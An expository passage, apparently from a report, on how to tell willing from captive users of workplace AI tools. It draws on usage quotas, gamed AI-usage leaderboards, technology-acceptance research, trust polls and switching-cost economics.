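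The log would be equally hard to interpret for people who seem not to check. Thirteen of the 25 said they never or rarely clicked on the sources beneath an AI answer. Ali and colleagues warn against treating this group as the people who trust the AI. Some had a simple question and needed nothing more than the answer. Others judged whether the answer was plausible, or compared it with what they knew from elsewhere. But some seem to have accepted answers mainly because they came from an official company system. One interviewee thought colleagues were "trusting AI too much", while another said the company tells staff they use AI at their own risk.

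People who barely used the tool also had varied reasons. Interviewees said that factory workers sometimes have no laptop and may not know the HR terms needed to phrase a question, so they ask a manager. Long-serving employees already know the rules and have fewer questions. Low use by either group does not necessarily indicate distrust.

The sample is small and probably favourable to the tool, since six of the ten interviewees had worked on its introduction or support. The comparison is still useful because employees could still use the old system. If the company closed that system, use of the new tool would probably rise without anyone liking it more. The company would also lose its record of the questions that employees prefer to take to the old system.

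### Keeping AI away from important work

Some employees in the HR study used AI summaries for general or low-risk questions and went to documents or people for the rest. This could be reluctance, since someone who has to use a tool they distrust can do so safely by giving it work that doesn't matter. But a user with well-calibrated trust would do the same with a tool that is good at simple questions and unreliable on difficult ones.

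Lack of training is another reason. In a survey of 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain, which its author described in a Fortune commentary (2026), nearly half of those who used AI tools had never received formal training. Among people without guidance, 36% deliberately limited their use to avoid mistakes. They may doubt themselves more than they doubt the AI. Another 17% said they pretend to use AI when someone asks. A survey or a manager's report would count those people as users even if an accurate log showed no use.

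Employees may also worry about how their AI use looks to others. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but not judging the quality of the work. Employees had a 68% chance of being trusted if they had not used AI and a 24% chance if they had. An employee who fully trusts an AI tool might therefore still avoid using it for work that such a supervisor will read.

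### Quotas and leaderboards

A usage target changes how people use a system as well as how often. At the Chinese medical-device company that required 200 queries a month, Gong and colleagues found that each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7–8% in the last few days. Salespeople don't need twice as much information at the end of every month, so much of the increase was probably a rush to reach the target. Three months after the rule began, about four in ten employees had never made a query, despite the threat of a fine.

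The repeated queries clustered near the deadline and became less common when the company lowered the target, although the assistant had not changed. This timing helps to distinguish queries made just to reach the target from those made in the hope of a better answer, which is a common reason for asking an AI the same thing again.

Use beyond the minimum is a better sign of willingness. After the target fell from 200 to 100, the share of active users who exceeded it by more than 10% rose from 5% to 25%. Some of them may have kept to the old target, since a small cluster remained near 200. Most encouragingly, employees whose monthly counts had not been close to 200 before the change kept their total use almost the same, but made fewer repeated or off-task queries and more original, work-related ones. The researchers could see only what employees asked, not whether they used the answers.

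Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored employees on their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding platform, and awarded them badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Employees who padded their scores increased Amazon's computing costs, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

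Amazon's announcement said that the leaderboard had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected another reason, which was that the leaderboard was easy to cheat and encouraged waste. Some admitted to cheating, including one who did so after managers said they weren't using AI enough. That case looks like captive use. The others are harder to classify, because a programmer who likes the tool might also run a few useless agents to beat a colleague or win a badge. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* says employees created the ranking, so some of the pressure may have come from colleagues rather than management.

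A high token count can also reflect real work. Meta took down its leaderboard after press coverage, but its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has defended heavy spending. According to Roytburg, Bosworth said his best engineer used tokens worth as much as the engineer's salary and was five to ten times more productive as a result. If Bosworth is right, that engineer could have the same score as someone running agents on pointless tasks. Roytburg connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

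Managers have targets of their own. In interviews for Tech Policy Press, middle managers said they were under pressure to show that they used AI every day, even when it did not help them or their teams. Some felt they had to post on LinkedIn about their "exciting" uses of AI. Enthusiastic reports from managers and high usage figures on an executive's dashboard may therefore both result from the same pressure.

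Mandates may become less effective over time. In a Washington Post article from November 2026, quoted by Slashdot, Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University said that compulsory AI tools may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and find ways to "mindlessly check the box". He recommends that companies encourage people to experiment and share what works, and present AI as a way to build skills. By July 2026, employers had begun to rethink incentives for volume of use as costs mounted, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

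However, staff may keep using a system after it stops being compulsory. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes an experiment at an online education company, where salespeople underused an algorithm that helped them match prospective students with teachers for a trial class. The researchers made its use compulsory for a time, only to test fairly how well it worked. CUHK Business School reports that staff kept using it afterwards, which the researchers had not expected. Some of these salespeople may have been reluctant at first because they had never properly tried the tool.

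These results can both be right. A short requirement gives people experience they would not have sought out, while a permanent quota gives them a reason to pad their numbers every month. The salespeople's use of the tool under the rule was weak evidence of what they wanted, but their continued use after it ended is much stronger, because they could have gone back to choosing teachers the old way. Some of that continued use could still be inertia, though the same inertia had kept them away from the tool before the rule.

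### Signs of reluctance and other explanations

None of these habits identifies a reluctant user by itself. Even an override rate, the share of a system's actions or suggestions that the user stops, changes or pre-empts, is hard to interpret without the reasons for each override. The table gives two explanations for each sign and the evidence that would help choose between them.

| Sign | If the user is reluctant | If the user is willing | Evidence that would help |
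|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the output | They expect mistakes and fear taking the blame for them | Mistakes are costly and checking is quick, or checking is part of the job | Whether they check less when little is at stake, and whether they would rather do the task by hand |
| Overriding the system | They doubt its decisions and would prefer to make them all | They know something it does not, have changed their plans, or already have what they need | The reason for each override, and whether the result improved |
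| Keeping a manual fallback | They are ready to return to the old method as soon as they can | They want cover for failures and unusual cases, or the old method is a familiar shortcut | Which tasks they take to the fallback, and which method they prefer overall |
| Limiting use to low stakes | They have to use it, so they give it work that does not matter | They know its weaknesses, lack training, or worry about what a manager will think | Whether they use it for more important work after training or a change in the manager's attitude |
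| Using only the required amount | They would stop if the rule went | Few of their tasks suit the system, and the target happens to cover them | The timing and content of their use, and what they do when the target falls or ends |

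## Surveys of required users and of the public

In many of these cases, it would help to ask workers what they would prefer. Researchers have surveyed employees about new software since the 1980s, and pollsters now regularly question the public about AI. They usually ask whether people use a system, find it useful or trust it, but seldom whether people would still use it if they were free to stop.

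### The technology acceptance model

The best-known theory of why people take up software at work is the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. According to the model, two beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, which leads to use. The first, perceived usefulness, is how much they think the system would improve their performance at work. The second, perceived ease of use, is how little effort they think it would take to use.

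Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, wrote six questionnaire items on how useful people find a program and six on how easy they find it to use, and tested them on 152 users of four computer programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with self-reported current use and 0.85 with expected future use. The correlations for perceived ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59. Davis suspected that ease of use affects usage mainly through usefulness, since people get more done with a program that takes less effort.

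These measures of use were self-reported, and users may have wanted their answers to look consistent. But Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, also found a strong link between intention and use among 107 students learning a word processor. After 14 weeks, the correlation was 0.63, so differences in intention accounted for about 40% of the differences in use. Whether students thought that other people wanted them to use the program made no difference to their intentions.

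Those students could choose whether to use the word processor. If a bank required its analysts to run every account through a new program, each analyst's use would depend largely on how many accounts she had. If all the analysts used it equally, the correlation between intention and use could not be calculated, because the formula divides by the spread in use, which would be zero. Intention would also lose its usual meaning, because an analyst might intend to use the program only to keep her job, whereas a student who intends to use a word processor probably likes something about it.

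### What changes when use is compulsory

Researchers first tried to repair the model by adding voluntariness as a moderator, a factor that strengthens or weakens the relationship between two others. In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Venkatesh and Davis (2000) surveyed 156 people at four organisations, two of which required staff to use a new system. They found that other people's expectations affected intentions to use a system only where use was compulsory and only while the system was new.

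Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues then tested the model and seven rivals on 215 employees at four more organisations (*User Acceptance of Information Technology*, 2003). An entertainment company let staff choose whether to use a new online meeting tool, and a telecoms company did the same with a new product database. Bank analysts and public-sector accountants had to use their new systems. The employees completed questionnaires just after training and again one and three months later, while system logs recorded how long they used the software.

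The table shows results for the extended version of Davis's model and for the link between intention and use. Each number is a standardised weight. A weight of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first factor tend to score half a standard deviation higher on the second, with the other factors held constant. Weights below 0.1 were not statistically significant.

| | Free to choose: after training | 1 month | 3 months | Required: after training | 1 month | 3 months |
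|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → intention | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ease of use → intention | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Others' expectations → intention | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Intention → logged use in the next period | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

In the bottom row, intention predicted logged use about as well among the bank analysts and accountants as among people who were free to choose, which suggests that the model does not simply fail under compulsion. Their use probably still varied because their employers required them to use the system but did not fix the number of minutes. There would be much less variation to predict if most people exactly met a quota.

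Because of this similarity, a good fit between intention and use is also no evidence that people are using a system freely. By the third month, an analyst could not have told from the weights alone which employees had a choice.

In the third row, the weight of other people's expectations fell to almost nothing within a month, although the systems were still compulsory. The pressure to use them may not have eased, because the weight reflects only differences between employees. If everyone feels the same pressure, the weight will be zero however strong that pressure is.

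Asking employees directly how voluntary their use was did separate those who had a choice from those who did not. On a scale from 1 (not voluntary) to 7 (completely voluntary), employees with a choice averaged about 6.5 and those without one averaged about 1.5, with very little variation within each group. People seem to know when a system is compulsory, at least when the rule is official.

### Satisfaction and symbolic adoption

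Other researchers concluded that intention was the wrong thing to measure. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) found that the usual relationships in acceptance models had changed for a compulsory system in the banking industry. *Modeling Citizen Satisfaction with Mandatory Adoption of an E-Government Technology* (Chan, Thong and colleagues, 2010) describes the 2002 results as showing that bank employees' attitudes towards the system were unrelated to their intentions to use it. Their intentions may have depended more on rewards and punishments.

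Venkatesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that attitudes did predict intentions among required users, with a weight that rose from 0.27 after training to 0.40 three months later. The results may differ because Brown's bank employees could not do their jobs without the system, whereas the employees in the later study may have had more say over how much they used theirs.

Chan and colleagues, including Venkatesh and Brown, recommended measuring satisfaction rather than intention. They surveyed 1,179 Hong Kong residents before and after the government issued them with a compulsory smart identity card, and found that beliefs about the card, such as how useful and easy to use it was, predicted satisfaction with it. Satisfaction is more informative than intention here because residents had to carry the card whether or not they liked it. Still, a resident could be satisfied with a quick, reliable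 card but prefer not to have to carry one.

Symbolic adoption, which means accepting an innovation mentally whether or not one uses it, comes closer to endorsement. The rural sociologists Gerald Klonglan and Walter Coward proposed the idea in 1970, and researchers later applied it to compulsory business software. A farmer who is convinced by a new machine but cannot afford it has adopted it symbolically. A payroll clerk who uses new software every day only because her employer has switched off the old system is using it without having adopted it symbolically.

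Researchers can measure symbolic adoption even when everyone uses the system, because users can still differ in how much they accept it. However, some acceptance may be resignation. A clerk who resented the software in January may have stopped thinking about the old system by December, and would then score higher on acceptance without having any more choice. It would help to ask her more than once about both acceptance and choice.

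### Electronic health records

Electronic health records in US hospitals are a clear historical example of near-universal use alongside widespread dissatisfaction. In 2008, fewer than one in ten hospitals had even a basic version of this software, which staff use to document care and order tests and drugs. A law passed in 2009 offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt it, and later reduced payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to those that did not. By 2021, 96% of non-federal acute-care hospitals had a certified system, according to the federal office for health IT.

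In 2017 and 2018, Edward Melnick of Yale University and colleagues asked 870 US physicians to rate their health record systems on the System Usability Scale. Respondents say how far they agree with ten statements about a product, and researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A typical product scores about 68. The physicians gave their systems an average of 45.9, in the bottom 9% of scores from earlier studies of other products.

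A hospital's login records would not have shown any of this, because doctors have to open the record to treat a patient. Sales figures would not have shown it either, because hospitals choose the software.

But when RAND, a US research institute, surveyed physicians in 30 practices in 2013, only about one in five wanted to return to paper, so the low score does not show that doctors wanted to give up electronic records. Many probably supported electronic records in general but were stuck with a particular product. Answers to "Would you rather stop using this?" therefore depend on whether the alternative is paper or better software. Usability is also separate from trust, since a doctor may hate the menus and still rely confidently on a patient's allergy list.

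### What the 2026 polls asked

Polls on AI show a similar gap between use and opinion, although most respondents are not required to use it. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University phoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March. Asked about eight activities, 51% said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. When asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI, only 21% chose "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever".

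The share of people who trusted AI most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and has since fallen by one point, well within the poll's margin of error of 3.3 points (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Some reports nevertheless said that trust had fallen. An article in The Decoder had the headline *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, although a subheading further down correctly said that trust had stayed flat. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, corrected the same mistake in October 2026. People's view of AI's effects did worsen, with the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rising from 44% to 55%.

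Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 49% used AI chatbots and 24% used them daily. Thirty per cent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users thought chatbots made them more productive and one in ten thought chatbots made them less productive. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one.

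These opinions are compatible, since a person can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what AI will do to jobs or privacy. We would also expect them in a product market trap, where people use a product mainly because others do, and Pew's questions do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Polls also differ in what they mean by trust. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 American adults how much they trusted AI to make recommendations or provide information, and asked a second sample about trusting it to make decisions or take actions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a question about trust in businesses rather than in AI itself.

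| Poll | What people said they trusted | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Information generated by AI | 21% "most" or "almost all" of the time |
| YouGov | AI to recommend or inform | 31% "a lot" or "somewhat" |
| YouGov, second sample | AI to decide or act | 18% at least "somewhat" |
| Gallup | Businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |

Gallup's figure was down from 31% in 2025, so trust in businesses' use of AI may have fallen slightly while trust in AI's output stayed level. Gallup found a larger drop among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%.

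The answer options also affect survey results. In Gallup's survey, 39% said that AI does more harm than good, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's. But Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac offered no such option, and it asked about AI's effect on people's daily lives rather than about AI in general. Much of the difference came from the wording, so comparing the two numbers directly could wrongly suggest that opinion had swung sharply between surveys.

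### Why a gap between use and trust does not show captive use

Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". If 51% of adults have used AI for research and only 21% trust its information most of the time, then at least 30% have used it for research without trusting it most of the time, even if everyone who does trust it has also used it for research. That is about six in ten of those who have used AI for research.

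However, people can benefit from a source they think is often wrong. Suppose it takes *s* minutes to answer a question without AI, and *c* minutes to ask AI and check its answer. If the answer is right with probability *p*, and the person starts again without AI whenever it is wrong, the average time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*s*. Using AI therefore saves time on average whenever *c* is less than *ps*.

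For example, if a search takes 20 minutes by hand, asking AI and checking its answer takes 4, and AI is right 40% of the time, using AI takes an average of 4 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 minutes. A person who trusts the answers "only some of the time" would still save an average of four minutes per question and have good reason to keep using AI. This calculation holds only if checking reliably catches mistakes, which is more likely for a train time than for a legal argument.

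The poll questions about use and trust also cover different things. Someone who used AI just once, to plan a holiday, counts as having used it for research, but may have been thinking of medical advice when asked about trust. People tend to use AI for tasks where a mistake would not matter much, so a general question about trust may understate how much they trust it for those tasks.

Accuracy is only one reason to want or reject a system. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Of those asked, 3% would rely solely on the AI, 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only a human. Some may have doubted the premise, but others may want a person to be responsible for the diagnosis. A hospital that removed the human reader could therefore turn patients who trust the AI into captive users of it.

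Comparisons between countries can also mislead because higher use of AI doesn't always come with higher trust. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, compared Denmark and Romania, the EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used it in the past three months, against 17.8% of Romanians. Yet Danes rated their trust in AI at 3.8 out of 7 on average, slightly below the Romanians' 4.1.

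The figures on use and the trust ratings come from different people, so together they don't show that Danes use AI in spite of their doubts. The figures on use are from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which surveyed the whole population in that age range. The trust ratings are from online panels of about 1,000 people per country, run for the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and 56% of the Romanian panel had a degree. In those panels, 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes used AI at least every few months, so Romania had slightly more use as well as slightly more trust.

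Lucau and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not claim to have explained the difference in use. They think digital skills and opportunities fit the data better than trust does. Danes were about five times as likely as Romanians to have used generative AI for work (27.2% against 5.2%) or in formal education (17.9% against 3.4%), but only about twice as likely to have used it privately. Some of the extra Danish use at work and in education may be compulsory, but Eurostat's figures do not show how much.

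Repeated Danish surveys give stronger evidence that use can grow without trust. Private use of generative AI rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, according to research cited by Lucau and colleagues, while an index of trust in AI remained low, at 0.41. These figures don't show why people started using it. They may have found good uses for a tool they were wary of, or felt they had to keep up.

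Survey counts of AI use can include people who did not really choose to use it. Pew found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, more than the 49% who use chatbots. Search engines put these summaries above the links by default, so some people may read them only because they come first.

Workers' complaints provide more direct evidence of compulsion. Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, found that 53% of reviews mentioning AI in 2026 were negative about it (Merchant, 2026, *Why office workers are turning against AI*). Fear of replacement made up 20% of the criticisms, and resentment at being "force-fed" AI tools made up 14%. Another 9% were complaints that the company was moving too slowly on AI.

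The most positive reviewers were mainly directors and other leaders, while insurance claims adjusters were 98% negative. Merchant argues that feelings about AI at work depend on how much power people have, including the power to decide when to use it. The pattern fits this argument, but leaders and claims adjusters also do different work and face different risks of losing their jobs. People who write reviews may have stronger feelings than those who do not, so the percentages do not show how common resentment is among all workers.

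### Willing users who hide it

Surveys and usage records can also miss people who want to use AI. The experiments with supervisors showed that employees can lose a manager's trust by using it, so they have a reason to use it less or not mention it.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how this affects behaviour at work. He hired 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise images. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would evaluate each worker, and the best 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for twice the pay. For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see.

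Participants switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when their use of it was private, and in 26.2% when it was visible. Visibility also lowered their accuracy, from 79.1% to 76.4%. Participants whose use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at judging when to follow the AI. They gave up correct answers and a better chance of more work to avoid looking dependent on it.

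This happened even though the workers knew the specialist had been told to judge them on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling a third group that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork did not remove the effect. Almog also found signs that workers feared seeming unsure of their own judgement. Workers could choose a trait for the public feedback on their profile, and the share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal their use of AI.

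Their fears were reasonable. Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, with pay that depended on choosing an accurate partner. They penalised a worker slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. The experiment covered short, simple tasks for an unfamiliar employer, so the effect may differ in size among colleagues who know each other. Almog thinks it could be larger in ordinary workplaces, where people are less sure how their managers will judge them.

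A company that looked only at the visible group would underestimate how much these workers wanted to use AI. Surveys can also underestimate AI use. Almog cites research by Ling and colleagues, who found that people underreported it even in a university survey with little at stake. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less.

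People also have a reason to exaggerate their AI use when managers reward it, like the workers who pretend to use AI when asked. The same employee might overstate her use to a boss who tracks adoption and understate it to a client who is paying for her expertise. Researchers therefore need to know who respondents think will see their answers.

### Questions that could detect captive use

To find captive users, a survey has to ask what makes people use the system, as well as what they think of it. "Would you use it if nobody required it?" is a good start, but a yes-or-no answer would miss people who would still use it, only less. The question also covers only one kind of constraint. The table lists a suggested question for each of the five main kinds.

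| Constraint | Possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement | If nobody required or expected you to use it, how many of last week's uses would you still have made? | Employees may fear that their manager will see the answer |
| No alternative | If you could get the same help from a person or the old system, which would you choose? | People who have never tried the alternative have to guess |
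| Switching costs | If you could take your data and settings to another product at no cost, would you stay? | People may forget the time needed to learn the new product |
| Other people's use | If everyone you compete with stopped using it too, would you want to continue? | The situation is hard to imagine, and people may answer about AI in general |
| Compulsion or habit | If you were starting again today, would you choose to use it as much as you do now? | People may not recognise a habit, or may not want to admit to one |

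Among people who have to use an AI system, a separate question about trust would distinguish those who rely on it reluctantly from the rest. A survey with only a trust question would put a programmer who willingly uses an assistant but tests all its code in the same group as a claims handler who has to use risk scores he doubts.

People may also give answers that suit their workplace. If colleagues look down on AI users, some employees may say "I only use it because I have to" as an excuse, and a survey might overcount captive users. It might undercount them in an office where managers celebrate adoption. Anonymous surveys run by an outside organisation would reduce both problems, although employees in a small team may still worry about being identified.

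People also may not know what they would do. Students' intentions explained only about 40% of the variation in their use of a word processor, even though it was a real program that they could use the same week. Predictions about a world without the employer's rule, or without competitors who use AI, are probably less accurate. Experience with a tool can also change what people choose. The salespeople who kept using an algorithm after a compulsory trial might have said beforehand that they would drop it as soon as they could.

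Companies can check such answers when a rule is about to change. Just before the Chinese medical-device company lowered its query target, it could have asked staff how many of their queries they would still make. If their predictions had roughly matched the 30% fall in queries that followed, the company would have had some reason to believe what they said they would do with no target.

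## Market data on switching and staying

Economists can study what people want from a product without asking them, by observing how they respond when prices, rules or alternatives change. Customers may stay because they are satisfied, because leaving would be expensive or inconvenient, or because they never reconsider. Retention, the share of customers who stay from one period to the next, is therefore an imperfect measure of satisfaction, though companies often treat it as a sign of it.

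### What leaving costs

According to Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), a customer faces a switching cost when they have invested in one seller and would have to repeat the investment with another. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) gives examples such as closing a bank account, learning a new software package, or giving up progress towards an airline's free flights. Marketing researchers usually sort these costs into three kinds.

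| Kind | What the customer loses by leaving | Example with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Time and effort | Rewriting saved instructions and learning a new interface |
| Financial | Money, or something with a clear price | Losing the rest of a prepaid year |
| Relational | A personal bond, or an attachment to a brand | Giving up an assistant whose manner has become familiar |

Blut, Frennea and colleagues, in *How procedural, financial and relational switching costs affect customer satisfaction*, combined results from over 133,000 customers and found that relational costs had the strongest association with buying again. This makes retention harder to interpret, because a person who stays with a bank out of fondness for its staff is getting something they value. *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs* describes the common approach of calling relational and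 financial costs "positive", since the customer would lose a benefit by leaving, and procedural costs "negative", since the customer would face a hassle. The division is useful but rough, because some financial costs, such as cancellation fees, are not benefits of staying.

Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish learning costs from transaction costs. Someone who has learned to use two assistants can switch between them without learning either again. But if switching means transferring files by hand, they have to do it every time they switch.

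Retention can be weak evidence of preference, as a simple model from the same survey shows. Two firms sell identical products, and each spends £10 per customer per year to provide them. Switching costs a customer £4. In the second year, the customer's current firm can charge just under £14, because moving to the rival would cost £14 in total, made up of its £10 price and the £4 switching cost. Both firms know this, so they compete for new customers by cutting the first-year price to £6. Every customer stays for the second year, although none prefers the product to its rival.

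Customers in this model pay £20 in total over the two years, the same as they would with no switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually work less well, and that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Klemperer adds that there is little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, though a few laboratory experiments suggest that they do. Either way, we would expect a cheap first year to be followed by high renewals at a higher price both when customers find leaving expensive and when they love the product.

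### Preference or inertia

Two AI products could each keep 90 of their 100 subscribers for a year, even if 90 of the first product's subscribers would choose it again from scratch and only 40 of the second's would. More months of retention data would not reveal this difference. Economists call it an identification problem when two different explanations predict the same observations. To tell the explanations apart, they need an additional fact that only one of the explanations predicts.

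Comparing newcomers with existing customers can help separate preference from inertia. The economist Benjamin Handel studied employees choosing between health plans at a firm where the premiums for comprehensive cover went up one year, and he described the results in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). Employees who joined that year chose at the new prices and had no earlier plan to fall back on. Those who had joined a year earlier had chosen at the old prices, and many of them would stay in comprehensive cover by default. Each group had about 1,500 employees, and their demographics were almost identical. The newest employees were much less likely to have comprehensive cover, which is hard to explain by a difference in taste.

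Handel then built a statistical model of employees' choices that accounted for their health risks, dislike of risk, and inertia. It implied that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year by keeping them from the plan that had become best for them. The exact amount depends on the model, since any reason for staying that the model left out, such as dread of the paperwork, would count as inertia. The difference between the two groups of employees is stronger evidence that people were staying in plans they would not have picked afresh, because it does not depend on the model.

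### A gap between newcomers and existing staff

Suppose an employer gave AI tool A to all its staff two years ago and now lets everyone choose between A and a rival, tool B. Among new recruits, 40% choose A, while 85% of existing staff in similar jobs still use it.

If the existing staff would have chosen as the recruits did, 40 in every 100 would have picked A anyway. The other 45 of the 85 who now use A do so because of something that has happened since they received it. They make up 53% of A's current users in the group, so the retention figure greatly overstates how well A would do in a fresh choice.

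The 45-point gap is an upper limit on the share of existing staff held in place by switching costs and inertia. The lower limit is zero, because two years of use may also have given people good reasons to prefer A. Consider four employees who all contribute to the gap:

- A paralegal has found that A is unusually good with contracts, which recruits have not had time to discover.
- An accountant knows A's commands by heart and works faster with it than with anything else.
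- A marketer's copy of A has two years of examples of the company's style, and its drafts need little editing.
- A manager has never looked at the menu where staff can change tools.

The manager keeps using A out of inertia. The paralegal has learned something true about A and would choose it again. The accountant and the marketer are harder to classify. Learning and personalisation have made A better for them than it would be for a recruit, but they also face a switching cost, because they would lose those advantages by moving.

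The employer could test both cases by removing the obstacles to switching. It might copy the marketer's examples into B and give the accountant a paid week to learn B's commands. If they then moved to B, those obstacles had been keeping them on a tool they liked less. If they stayed, A probably suits them for other reasons. If the paralegal's explanation is right, recruits who try both tools for several months will drift towards A.

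The upper limit holds only if using A has not put anyone off it. Suppose 10 of the 40 people who would have picked A grew tired of it and moved to B. Then only 30 of the 85 remaining users would choose A afresh, and the other 55 would be staying for some other reason.

The two groups also have to be comparable. Recruits may be younger or have used B at university, and existing staff who hated A may have left. Handel's groups were unusually well matched because they had joined only a year apart. Health plans are also a simpler case than AI tools, which can adapt their answers to a user over time.

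Even the recruits' 40% may include some captive use. If the rest of the department shares its work in A, a recruit who prefers B may pick A to fit in. Farrell and Klemperer call this a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. It raises A's share among both recruits and existing staff, so it doesn't show up in the gap between them. The comparison can detect only effects that build up with a person's own use.

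### Whether past purchases change later ones

Where there are no newcomers to compare, researchers can look at the order in which people buy things. Two households might each buy orange juice ten times, five times from brand A and five times from brand B. One alternates between the brands, while the other buys A five times in a row and then B five times in a row. The second household usually buys the same brand as last time, a pattern that a fixed taste for each brand would not produce.

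A household might switch from brand A to brand B and keep buying B because of a temporary change of taste, for instance if somebody went off A. Prices help to rule this out. If the household first tried B because it was on offer, and then kept buying it at full price, the first purchase probably influenced the later ones. Economists call this effect of earlier choices on later ones state dependence.

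Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found state dependence that neither lasting differences in taste nor temporary changes could explain. They then compared three explanations for it. Shoppers might stick with a brand because looking for alternatives takes effort, because they have learned how good it is, or because buying it has made them like it more. The data fitted the third explanation, which they call loyalty, but not the other two.

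In later work, Kong, Dubé and Daljord found that habitual brand loyalty accounted for over 90% of repeat purchases in some product categories. But these estimates depend heavily on method. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues report in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that common ways of handling the choices people made before the data began can distort the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of up to 2 to 2.5.

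Switching costs expressed in money can also be misleading. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal by Shum, who estimated that changing brands cost households an average of $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Picking up a different box takes little effort, so the figure makes more sense as a measure of how strongly households had come to favour their usual cereal.

This complicates the definition of inertia as staying with a choice that one would not make today. A shopper who bought brand B by accident and grew to like it would choose it today, but without that accident might be just as happy with A. Farrell and Klemperer mention a finding from social psychology that people change their preferences in favour of things they have already chosen or been given. History can therefore influence a choice without the person regretting it, so an AI company that found state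 dependence among its users would still need to ask whether they were glad to have stayed.

### When a rule makes leaving cheaper

A third method uses a change imposed from outside, such as a regulator letting customers keep their phone number when they switch companies. The rule makes leaving easier but doesn't change the quality of the service. If 2% of customers left each year before the rule and 8% left afterwards, the extra 6% had probably been staying to keep their numbers. The other 92% might be content, or something else might still be making it hard for them to leave.

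A phone company that expects to lose customers once they can keep their numbers may cut its prices, and some people who had felt trapped will then stay for the better deal. The rise in departures would then understate how many people the old rule had kept from leaving, so it helps to study prices as well as departures. Farrell and Klemperer cite work by Viard on how number portability affected prices for toll-free numbers in the United States.

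An AI company could create a similar test by introducing a tool that moves a user's saved memory to a rival. The tool would have to work well, and users would have to know about it.

### Hostages and willing stayers

Marketing researchers have long known that repeat customers can be unhappy. In a 1995 article summarised in MSDBOK's *Customer Types*, Jones and Sasser sorted customers by satisfaction and loyalty. The best-known of their unhappy types is the "hostage", whom CustomerThink describes as a customer who is not satisfied but will buy again, typically because of a contract, an order from their employer or a lack of competition. Bansal and colleagues similarly distinguished customers who are committed to a company because they feel attached to it from those who have few other options.

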